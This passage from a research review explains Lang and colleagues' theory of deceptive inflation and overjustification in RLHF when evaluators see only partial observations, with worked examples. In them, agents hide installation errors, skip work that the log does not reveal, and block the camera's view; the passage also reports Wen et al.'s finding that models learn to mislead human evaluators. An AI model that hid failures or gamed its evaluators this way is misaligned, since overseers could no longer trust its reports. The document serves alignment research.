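The outcome is worse when CUDA will probably fail. If p is below one third, the agent should stop after the drivers, because the likely loss of 5 points outweighs the unlikely gain of 10. RLHF never trains it to stop, because a hidden attempt has a higher observed return than stopping. The difference is p(10 + h(5 + r)), which is positive however suspicious the evaluator is. If the attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the log looks much better.

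The evaluator's suspicion changes only which mistake the agent learns. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and h = 0.5, the agent learns to try the installation and hide the errors, for a true return of −3.4, when stopping would have earned 1. With h = 0.9, it learns to try the installation without hiding the errors, for a true return of −2.5, because an agent that stopped would look as if it were hiding a failure, and the evaluator would expect a return of −4.4 from its log.

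Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by computer. They gave a simulated evaluator every pair of possible trajectories, fitted a reward model to the exact probabilities of the evaluator's choices, and computed the policy that maximizes the learned reward. Over a grid of values for r and h, with p = 0.5, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts. The experiment confirms the algebra but does not measure how suspicious real evaluators are.

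### Observed return and two kinds of error

The general setup is reinforcement learning with an added observation function O, which maps each state to what the evaluator sees. Applying O to every step of a trajectory s gives a sequence of observations, O(s). The agent sees the full state, whereas in the 2018 proposal for reward modeling the agent had only partial observations.

The evaluator forms a belief about what happened. B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to trajectory s′ after seeing observations o. Any probability distribution will do, and the evaluator need not have reasoned well to reach it. If G(s) is the true return of a trajectory, the observed return is the average of G under this belief:

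G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The true return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the trajectories it produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same trajectories. The evaluator compares two trajectories by the Bradley-Terry rule, using observed returns in place of true ones.

For each trajectory, the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ are

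E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of them is above zero for any trajectory. In the table above, a hidden failure has a true return of −5 and an observed return of −2, so its overestimation error is 3. Half of the attempts fail, so the policy's average overestimation error is 1.5.

Two definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, which in the main theorem is the truly best one.

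- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both behaviors for the podcast host Daniel Filan with examples from cleaning the house as a child. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who were watching television, would see him working was overjustification. The detour took longer and got in their way, but it raised their opinion of his cleaning.

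Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets their advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If they spend the whole hour going through the past week in detail, the advisor learns more about the work, but the meeting is less useful. The name comes from the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people who receive an outside reward for a task lose their own motivation to do it.

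### Proof at the user's expense

The second software example produces overjustification. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. A verbose option also reports success, but it fills the log with output that the user would rather not see.

Counting only points earned after Python is in place, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, and a failure −1. If the log confirms Python but doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have succeeded quietly or skipped NumPy. An evaluator who assigns probability t to success therefore credits any such log with 5t points.

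With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the returns are as follows.

| After installing Python, the agent | True return | Observed return, t = 0.9 | Observed return, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator rewards the agent for skipping the work, and a skeptical one rewards it for the verbose log. The rewarded behavior changes at t = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, which is 0.3 here. Verbose logging gives the user half a point less per task than a quiet installation.

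The user wants the quiet installation, but its observed return never exceeds that of skipping NumPy. Skipping produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure, so its observed return is higher by (1 − p)(5t + 1). This difference is positive for every level of trust unless the installation is certain to succeed.

The simulated experiment largely confirmed this threshold too, although in four settings the agent learned to log verbosely when under the formula it should have skipped NumPy. This is probably because the experiment's reward model added up a fixed reward for each state. A failed NumPy installation looks 1 point worse than stopping when Python is missing, but 1 + 5t points worse when Python is in place, because only then can a quiet log be taken as a sign of possible success. No fixed reward per state can match both differences. In the CUDA example, fixed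 rewards do match every observed return, which is consistent with the perfect agreement between the experiment and the formula there.

Agents can also learn to hide or reveal events they did not cause. In one of the paper's examples, chance decides where an episode starts, and the evaluator cannot tell a terrible start from a mildly good one. Suppose the terrible start is worth −10 and the good state 1, or 0.9 when the agent reaches it a step later. An agent with a terrible start does best by passing through the good state, for a total of −9.1, but this reveals the terrible start. If the agent skips the good state, an evaluator who considers the two starts equally likely estimates the total at −4.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to skip the good state, giving up 0.9 points to hide its bad luck. If the signs are reversed, the agent learns to give up 0.9 points to reveal its good luck.

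### The theorem and its proof

Lang and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 4.5, has three conditions:

- The observation function is deterministic, so the same state always looks the same.
- The policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but does not maximize J.
- The policy π* maximizes J but does not maximize J_obs.

Under these conditions, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

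The proof starts from a single trajectory. If the evaluator overrates it, E⁺ is the whole gap between observed and true return and E⁻ is zero. If they underrate it, E⁻ is the size of the gap and E⁺ is zero. In both cases E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is higher. The left side must therefore be higher too, which means that π_obs has a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

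If overestimation has risen, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If underestimation has fallen, it shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

In the CUDA example, J_obs − J is 0 for the best policy and 1.5 for the one that hides errors, and the increase comes entirely from overestimation. In the NumPy example with t = 0.9, skipping the installation counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The evaluator overrates skipping by 4.5 points on average. The evaluator also underrates the quiet installation by 0.25, and this error disappears when the agent skips it.

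The theorem in the main text requires that π* does not maximize J_obs, but the version in the paper's appendix omits this condition. It matters when two policies tie. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, if the evaluator's suspicion is exactly 5/6, hiding errors and showing them both have an observed return of 3.5. Hiding is truly worse and makes the evaluator overrate the agent, but its J_obs is not higher, so it does not count as deceptive inflation. It does not count as overjustification either, because underestimation is zero for both policies. Ties like this require an exact coincidence, and the condition excludes them.

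Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality that also holds for ties. Write Δ for J_obs − J, the amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy on balance. Then

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

The evaluation's overestimate, Δ, must rise by at least as much as the true return falls. When the agent hides CUDA errors at h = 0.5, Δ rises by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5. At the tie, Δ rises by 0.5 and the true return falls by the same amount. This version also bounds the size of the error, whereas the original labels apply to any increase or decrease, however small.

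The proof holds for any two policies where one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other. The policies need not be optimal, so the proof also applies to policies partway through training.

### Unlimited labels and a perfect learner

Lang and colleagues remove the sources of error that led to overoptimization in the experiments. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly, and a training algorithm that finds the best policy for the learned reward.

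The learner in the analysis assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited data, it knows the exact probability that the evaluator prefers any trajectory to any other. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the log-odds of that preference equal the difference between the two observed returns, times a constant that reflects how consistent the evaluator is. Comparing every trajectory with one fixed trajectory therefore recovers G_obs for all of them, up to an added constant that does not affect which policy is best. The learner treats the result as G, so training maximizes J_obs. The same holds for DPO, because the reward implied by its policy fits the same choices.

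More labels therefore bring the learned reward closer to G_obs but no closer to G where the two differ. A developer who tested the reward model on new comparisons from the same evaluator would find no errors beyond the evaluator's inconsistency. In terms of the 2022 experiment, J_obs would be the gold reward, and its curve would keep rising while the agent learned to hide errors.

True return can still rise and then fall, as it does in overoptimization. Suppose an agent in the CUDA example, with p, r and h as in the first table, starts by choosing among its three options at random, for an average true return of 2.5. With a KL penalty of λ = 1.5, the best policy for J_obs hides errors about 66% of the time and has a true return of 3.15. Without a penalty, it always hides them and the true return is 3. Light optimization raises true return mostly by teaching the agent to stop giving up after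 the drivers. Heavier optimization lowers it, mostly by replacing visible errors with hidden ones. A better reward model would not change this curve, though a developer who saw only the curve might blame the reward model.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues need deterministic observations only to show that RLHF maximizes J_obs. If the same trajectory could look different on different viewings, each recorded choice probability would be an average over what the evaluator might have seen, so the logarithm of the odds would no longer give the difference in observed returns. The equation linking the two errors to J_obs − J holds even if observations are random. Deterministic observations can still be ambiguous, since many states may produce the same log.

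A stronger assumption is that the evaluator's belief stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. In the CUDA example, h stays at 0.5 even after the agent has learned to hide every failure and a quiet log always means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs = J for an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy, understands the environment and reasons as an ideal Bayesian. Such an evaluator would sometimes be wrong about a single log, but their beliefs would be correct on average over the logs that the policy produces.

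For the agent that hides errors, this evaluator would expect −5 from a quiet log and 11 from a success, which average to the true return of 3. For the agent that stops after the drivers, the evaluator would expect 1 from the same quiet log. The evaluator would therefore have to know which agent produced the log before scoring it, and someone who knows an agent that well could rate the agent without reading the log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic and do not use it elsewhere.

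Real evaluators fall in between, since they can learn from experience what agents tend to do. Filan pointed out that the evaluator's beliefs would have to match the agent they produce. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, such a match is possible. Evaluators who discover that quiet logs hide failures become more suspicious, and once h passes 5/6 the agent learns to show its errors. Quiet logs then stop appearing, so the evaluators see nothing that contradicts their suspicion.

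In the NumPy example, the same process ends badly. Trusting evaluators find that the agent skipped the work and lose their trust. Once t is below 0.3, the agent logs verbosely, so the evaluators see no more quiet logs that could test their skepticism, and the user keeps getting output they do not want. Filan described overjustification as a tax on being cautious. Emmons agreed but did not consider it a new danger. He saw it as a trade-off between getting the work done and staying informed, and as a helpful counterweight to deception, because the same training that rewards hiding failures also rewards showing real successes.

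Good reasoning cannot make up for missing information. In Emmons's example, an agent works in a room without a camera. Even an evaluator with a perfectly calibrated idea of what agents usually do there can't tell a good agent from a bad one.

The other simplifications mostly favor the evaluator. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, one can work out how much a person values each outcome from the exact frequency of their mistakes, which is far more than one can learn from real choices. Lang and colleagues call the rule optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, so the agent cannot tell the evaluator anything directly. This leaves out cases like their example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing.

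The model's assumption that the evaluator holds a belief about every detail of every state is harder to judge, since people form impressions of a few features that matter to them. The definitions still make sense for such people because they depend only on the return that the evaluator expects. But without explicit probabilities, thresholds such as 5/(5 + r) are illustrations, not predictions of where a real agent would start to hide errors.

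The theorem also does not determine how often J_obs and J favor different policies. An evaluator can be badly wrong about a policy that is still the best available. Suppose one option is excellent when it works but usually goes wrong, and another is only fairly good but looks the same to the evaluator as the first does when it works. The agent should choose the fairly good option, and training on observed return can lead it to do so, even though the evaluator gives the agent too much credit.

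### Whether the result is trivial

One objection is that the theorem only formalizes an obvious fact. If two states look the same to an evaluator, the evaluator's feedback can't favor the better one.

Lang and colleagues include this case in their appendix to show that the problem does not come from how they model human choices. An agent chooses among three actions that lead to outcomes a, b and c, but the action meant to reach c has a small chance of leading to a instead. The evaluator cannot tell b from c. Suppose that c is worth 10, b is worth 1 and a is worth 0. If that chance is 5%, the action meant to reach c is worth 9.5 on average.

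No matter how the evaluator chooses, b and c end up with the same learned reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for a, the agent picks b, because b never slips. If it is lower, the agent picks a. Either way, the agent has no reason to pick c. Changing how the evaluator weighs the options cannot help, because the evaluator never receives the information needed to tell b from c.

The theorem shows what behavior results, which the obvious fact alone doesn't. Emmons told Filan that people had long speculated about deceptive AI, and that the paper was meant to explain precisely how such failures arise in a training method already in wide use. The examples also aren't limited to pairs of states that look the same. The NumPy agent learns to log verbosely, even though a verbose log shows clearly what happened, because the quiet log is ambiguous and makes the better option look bad.

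The objection is stronger against the labels. Once J_obs is defined, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, and any policy that looks better but is worse must receive at least one label. Some policies fit their label poorly. In another of the paper's examples, an evaluator confuses an excellent action with a disastrous one, so the agent takes a mediocre action that looks safer. The agent explains nothing, but its behavior still counts as overjustification because the evaluator would have underrated the excellent action by more. The theorem reliably identifies which estimation error changed, but not always why the agent's behavior changed it.

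### Whether "deception" is the right word

The word "deception" usually implies an intention to mislead, and some researchers define it to require intent, but the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't refer to what the agent knows or wants. An agent could meet the definition without ever representing the evaluator's beliefs. The NumPy agent that skips its work could also meet it, although that agent conceals nothing and just stops while the evaluator assumes the best.

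Lang and colleagues take their definition of deception from a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, who describe it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error corresponds to the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs corresponds to the other goal, since the policy earns more reward by appearing better. Emmons told Filan that the definition is deliberately independent of the agent's inner workings. It is meant to cover an agent that learns by trial and error that hiding errors earns better ratings, whether or not the agent understands why.

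Filan pointed out that, under this definition, whether a policy is deceptive can depend on how badly the evaluator forms beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door, which leads a very confused person to conclude that it has cleaned the whole house. The definition could count this as deception, though most people would blame the person's reasoning. Emmons argued that the definition matches ordinary usage best when the policy results from training. If the person rewarded the robot for opening the refrigerator, training would make it do so more often, and the false belief would then be the reason for the behavior.

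The reference policy rules out other odd verdicts. An agent that sits still does not count as deceptive for failing to read out page 79 of the phone book, because the definition counts only errors about the return, and only relative to a policy that does the task well. The authors considered allowing any reference policy but decided against it because the choice could change the definition's meaning too much. Filan noticed that comparing against the best policy can make an agent count as deceptive because that policy happens to keep the evaluator unusually well informed.

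The definition therefore describes an agent's behavior and its effect on the evaluator, but it does not support conclusions about motive. Motive matters when developers decide how to respond. If an agent hides errors only because hiding them earned better ratings, showing evaluators the full log during training should remove the habit, but an agent that aims to keep its evaluators ignorant might look for something else they cannot see.

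## What can be learned when the evaluator's view is known

Ordinary RLHF treats every comparison as if the evaluator had seen the whole trajectory. A developer who knows what the evaluator saw and concluded from it could instead treat each comparison as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator approves of a log because they think the agent stopped, their approval is evidence that stopping is good, whatever the agent really did. Lang and colleagues worked out how much of the true return a learner could recover this way. The learner can recover all of it in the NumPy example, but in the CUDA example the evaluator's choices do not determine whether the agent should hide its errors.

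### The ambiguity theorem

The learner in this analysis knows the matrix B, which represents the evaluator's beliefs. Each row of B corresponds to a set of observations the evaluator might see and each column to a trajectory. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that trajectory after seeing those observations. Multiplying B by the vector of true returns gives the return the evaluator expects from each set of observations.

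In the earlier example with outcomes a, b and c, the evaluator cannot tell b from c. Suppose they consider the two equally likely.

| The evaluator sees | Belief in a | Belief in b | Belief in c | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome b or c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The true returns are 0, 1 and 10. The learner finds from unlimited comparisons that the second observation is worth 5.5 points more than the first. Returns of 1 and 10 for b and c are consistent with this, but so are 10 and 1, or 111 and −100. An agent trained on returns of 10 for b and 1 for c would pursue b and avoid c.

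The changes to the returns that B cannot detect make up its kernel. Here they are all the changes that add some amount to b and subtract the same amount from c. Not every change in the kernel is possible, though, because a return is a sum of rewards for the states along a trajectory, and some lists of returns cannot arise from any such rewards. The ambiguity is the overlap, meaning the changes that B cannot detect and that some reward function could produce. Theorem 5.2 holds that a return function fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when it has the form

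G + G′ + c

where G is the true return function, G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant.

The proof uses the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the choice probabilities determine the differences between expected returns. Two return functions therefore produce the same choices exactly when their expected returns differ by the same constant c for every observation. Each row of B adds up to 1, so subtracting c from the difference between the two functions leaves a remainder that B maps to zero. Rewards could also produce this remainder, because giving every state the same reward produces a constant return.

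If the evaluator sees everything, the ambiguity is zero and the theorem reduces to the familiar result that comparisons determine returns up to a constant. Lang and colleagues show that random noise in the observations can also be harmless. If the noise does not erase any differences between trajectories, the choices of an ideal Bayesian evaluator who considers every trajectory possible determine the returns, even if the learner does not know what the evaluator saw.

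### Why one installation task is ambiguous and the other is not

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both kinds of success equally likely when they see the message. Then adding x points to a success with errors hidden and subtracting x points from a success with errors shown leaves every return the evaluator expects unchanged. Lang and colleagues prove that this change belongs to the ambiguity, however large x is.

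With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for hiding a failure, hiding errors earns a true average of 3 points and showing them earns 3.5. The change turns these averages into 3 + x/2 and 3.5 − x/2, so hiding looks better when x exceeds 0.5. So a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs could still teach the agent to hide its errors.

The returns of stopping and of a hidden failure also remain ambiguous, because the evaluator reads the quiet log as a hidden failure with probability h and as stopping otherwise. Raising the return of stopping by s and lowering that of a hidden failure by s(1 − h)/h leaves the log's average return unchanged. A completely empty log, without even the drivers, does not separate the two returns, because the agent may have tried CUDA without the drivers and hidden that failure too, and the example assumes the evaluator is equally suspicious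 of both logs.

In the NumPy example, an empty log has only one explanation, which is that the agent did nothing. The learner can use this clear case to interpret the unclear one:

1. When Python is missing, a visible NumPy failure is worth 1 point less than stopping. Both logs are unambiguous, so the evaluator's choices reveal this difference correctly.
2. Rewards belong to states, so a failure must also be worth 1 point less than stopping when Python is in place.
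3. The log that shows Python and a NumPy failure is unambiguous. Adding 1 point to its value gives the value of stopping after Python.
4. The quiet log mixes stopping with quiet success, which the evaluator gives probability t. If t is 0.9, the quiet log looks 4.5 points better than stopping really is, and dividing by 0.9 gives 5 points for a quiet success. If t is 0.1, it looks 0.5 points better, and dividing by 0.1 gives 5 points again.

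The learner therefore reaches the right answer with either a trusting or a skeptical evaluator, unless t is exactly zero. The second step is crucial because, if the penalty for a failure could depend on whether Python was installed, the learner could infer nothing about the unclear case from the clear one.

### The adapted method in four test cases

Lang and colleagues tried the idea on both tasks, with largely the same simulated evaluator and procedure as in their check of the thresholds. Unlike ordinary RLHF, the adapted version used the evaluator's true beliefs to interpret the choices. The penalty r for a hidden failure or a verbose log was 1 in every case.

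| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF learns to | Adapted method learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | h = 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | h = 0.9 | Install, showing errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy | 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 0.5 | t = 0.1 | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

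The adapted method found the best policy in three of the four cases. Both NumPy successes follow from the theory. The third success was the second CUDA case, where the theory predicts ambiguity. Lang and colleagues write, "we consider this to be luck."

The size of the margin may explain the difference between the two CUDA cases. In the first, a shift of just over half a point between the two kinds of success is enough to make hiding errors look best. In the second, the same kind of shift would have to exceed 35 points to change the policy, and a shift between stopping and a hidden failure would have to exceed 3.5 points. In each case, all ten training runs ended with the same policy, which suggests that the procedure tends to settle on returns inside the wider margin, though it may not do so on another task.

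The second CUDA case also shows that the adapted method does not correct the evaluator. The suspicious evaluator would still judge stopping after the drivers to be worse than the visible attempt that ordinary RLHF produced, and so would prefer the agent that is actually worse. A developer using the adapted method has to trust the belief model over the evaluator's stated opinion of the finished agent.

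When ambiguity remains, modeling the evaluator can lead to a worse policy than simply maximizing the observed return. Lang and colleagues found an example in which this happens for some of the return functions that fit the feedback. They suggest looking for learners that act cautiously when several return functions fit, and mixing cheap labels based on partial observations with a few expensive ones based on full observations. In the CUDA example, two kinds of fully observed comparison would be enough, one between the two kinds of success and one between stopping and a hidden failure.

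### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

No developer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers the case where the assumed belief matrix is slightly wrong and there is no ambiguity. Let ρ be a limit on the size of the error in the matrix. The learner picks the return function G̃ whose expected returns under the assumed beliefs come closest to the evaluator's actual ones. If ρ is small enough, then

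‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The double bars measure the overall size of a list of returns. Q does not depend on ρ, so halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound on the error in the returns. Q is a polynomial in the size of the belief matrix when applied to returns that rewards can produce, and in a measure of how close that matrix comes to losing information about those returns. The theorem also leads to a limit on how much true return the learned policy can lose.

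Q can be large, as the NumPy example shows. Suppose the evaluator's true t is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8. The learner divides 4.5 by 0.8 and values a quiet success at about 5.6 points instead of 5, so the quiet installation is still the best choice. If the true t is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, it divides 0.5 by 0.2 and gets 2.5 points. The quiet installation then appears to earn 0.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one, so the agent learns to log verbosely. The learner's belief is off by 0.1 both times, but the error matters more in the second case because a very skeptical evaluator gives a quiet success so little weight that their feedback barely depends on its value, and the learner has to scale up a weak signal.

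The theorem requires the ambiguity to be zero, so it does not apply to the CUDA example. A developer would also have to write down the belief matrix, which has a column for every trajectory, and a task with 10 states and 20 steps can have up to 10²⁰ trajectories. Beliefs differ between evaluators and may change as evaluators get to know the agent.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop the matrix of beliefs about whole trajectories and assume that an evaluator thinks in features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Each trajectory has a list of true feature strengths, and each observation has a list of the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The evaluator gives every feature a value. The true return is the sum of these values weighted by the true strengths,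 and the evaluator's rating is the same sum weighted by the believed strengths. A learner that knows both lists can work out the values from the ratings and then use them to score any trajectory by its true features.

In one of their examples, a child named Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
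| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 and moral lessons −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much Alice will like any other story, as long as only these four features matter to her.

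Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no ambiguity. This holds if the true feature list of every trajectory is a weighted sum of the believed feature lists in the data. Prior knowledge can make up for missing data. Without story 3, the ratings contain no information about scariness, but a developer who knows that Alice values scariness exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons can still work out that scariness is worth 1.

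In another of their examples, an evaluator misses a vulnerability in a program. If that is the only vulnerable program in the data, the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, so no rating depends on how they value vulnerabilities. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits the feedback perfectly. Adding one program whose vulnerability the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though they still misjudge the first program.

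The fix works because the learner knows which program the evaluator misread. Suppose valid code is worth 5 points and a vulnerability costs 8. The evaluator rates two vulnerable programs, giving 5 to the one they misread as clean and −3 to the other. Ordinary RLHF would treat these as ratings of the same kind of code and settle near their average of 1, which reduces the penalty for vulnerabilities to about 4 points. A learner with the belief model would treat the 5 as a rating of clean code and recover the full 8-point penalty.

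The evaluator must notice every kind of flaw at least sometimes, and the learner must know when they did. This is weaker than requiring the evaluator to always be right. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of flaw, the learner cannot infer how bad it is, even by modeling the evaluator's beliefs.

### Building a belief model from an AI model

A developer does not have a list of an evaluator's features either, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute belief model can be used in place of the true one. A substitute covers the true model if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model allows. They prove that if the substitute is also complete, then any feature values in it that match the evaluator's ratings give the correct return for every trajectory.

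There is a tradeoff between covering and completeness. A substitute with more features can represent more ways of judging, so it is more likely to cover the true model. But it also allows more return functions that fit the same ratings, so its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's. A developer can reduce the ambiguity by adding observations or by ruling out implausible values.

Their practical proposal takes the features from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Researchers have found that many concepts people use correspond to directions in such a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If both the true and the believed strengths of the evaluator's features are weighted sums of these activations, the activations can stand in for the features. The developer would first compute activations that represent what the evaluator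 believes about each observation, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's ratings. They would then apply the same weights to the activations the model produces when it reads the full trajectory.

The difficult part is getting activations that leave out what the evaluator missed. If the evaluator lacked information that even a more capable reader could not have recovered from the same log, the developer can give the model only what the evaluator saw. Training then resembles ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model reads the evaluator's log during training and the full trajectory afterwards. If the evaluator saw everything but did not understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

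They call this step the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its activations, and they cite work in which activations revealed whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. If the activations still represented a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, the developer would again associate a good rating with vulnerable code.

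Comparisons cause a smaller problem because they determine ratings only up to a constant. This is harmless if the feature strengths of every trajectory add up to the same total. Activations don't have this property, so the unknown constant could distort the returns. Lang and Forré leave the size of this effect to experiments.

Their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal. The 2024 experiments tested only the more basic idea of using known beliefs, on two tasks with seven or fewer states and a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the researchers wrote. They did not test whether a developer could learn a real person's beliefs accurately enough. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators in small environments, where researchers can compute the ambiguity and check the predictions, and then varying how much the evaluator sees.

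### When a helpful assistant hides information

In all these examples, agents hide errors because a favorable impression earns reward. An assistance game removes this motive because the person and the AI assistant share a goal, which the person knows and the assistant may have to work out. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons and three colleagues study a version in which the person and the assistant each receive their own partial observations. Either may act first, or both may act at once. Lang and Forré describe the person in this paper as forming rational beliefs from a prior over the assistant's policy, and interference as behavior that leaves the person more uncertain about the state of the world.

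An assistant that shares the person's goal gains nothing by looking good, but it can still have reasons to hide things. Suppose the assistant knows that a program will crash, but it can't send a message. It can only block a routine notice that the person would find slightly useful. If the two have agreed that a missing notice means "do not launch", blocking the notice deprives the person of a little information but lets them avoid the crash.

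An assistant may also hide information to learn what a person wants. Suppose it will order ten future lunches for someone who prefers one of two dishes by 2 points, but it does not know which. Today one dish is cheaper by an amount worth 3 points. If the person sees the prices, they will choose the cheaper dish whatever their taste, and the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant hides the prices, the person will choose the dish they prefer, so the assistant learns their taste. Hiding the prices lowers today's score by half a point on average, but it raises the score on each later order by an average of 1 point compared with guessing.

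Both reasons disappear if the assistant and the person can talk, since the assistant could warn about the crash and ask about lunch. But the assistant still has a reason to hide information if the person makes mistakes. Suppose option A is worth 2 points more than option B on half of all days and 6 points more on the rest. A Boltzmann-rational person who can see which kind of day it is picks A 88% of the time on the first kind and 99.8% on the second, and loses 0.13 points on average through wrong choices. If the assistant hides the kind of day, the person expects a gap of 4 points, picks A 98% of the time, and loses only 0.07. Hiding it helps because A is better on both kinds of day, and seeing the smaller gap only makes the person more likely to choose B by mistake.

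Hidden information alone therefore doesn't show that an assistant is at fault. The NumPy example was a mild case of this, since the user wants the quiet installation even though it shows them less than the verbose one.

The definition of deceptive inflation depends on the reference policy for the same reason. On days when A is better by only 2 points, the person cannot see this and overestimates what they are getting. Their average overestimation error is therefore higher than with an assistant that reveals everything, and the observed return is also higher because they choose better. The helpful assistant thus counts as deceptive when the reference is the fully open assistant, but not when it is the best available policy, as in the main theorem, because hiding the kind of day is itself the best policy.

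## Experiments in which evaluators were misled

The evaluators in Lang and colleagues' experiments were simulated. Trained systems have also misled real people, and OpenAI has described how its users' approval helped push a chatbot toward flattery. In some of these cases the evaluators could not see what mattered, while in others they could see it but lacked the time or skill to check it.

### A hand in front of the camera

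In the earliest case, from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the robot had learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball.

The proxy reward was the reward model's estimate of what people would prefer, and the true objective was for the hand to hold the ball. OpenAI published one short animation of the trick but no counts of how often it occurred, so it is unclear whether the trick became more common during training.

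This case closely fits Lang and colleagues' theorem because the evaluators lacked information. A flat image does not show depth directly, so even a person who studied the clip for an hour might have been fooled.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. But developers can add a cue like this only after someone notices the failure.

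### Reading and programming under time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a language model better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often. In earlier experiments, researchers had typically induced misleading behavior through prompts, training examples or rewards designed for the purpose. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it also appears when nobody intends it.

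The experiments used two tasks with independently established answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 received a question about a passage and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and three to five people working without a time limit had settled which answer was correct. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and there were 34 tests on average.

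The researchers used two proxy rewards for the reading task. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same dataset. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots.

There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule instead. It rewarded a program for passing its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements. The correlation was 0.63 between different people's judgements, and 0.49 between people's judgements and actual correctness.

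People then judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had screened out careless applicants, paid more for correct judgements, and did not tell the evaluators which model had produced an output.

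Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

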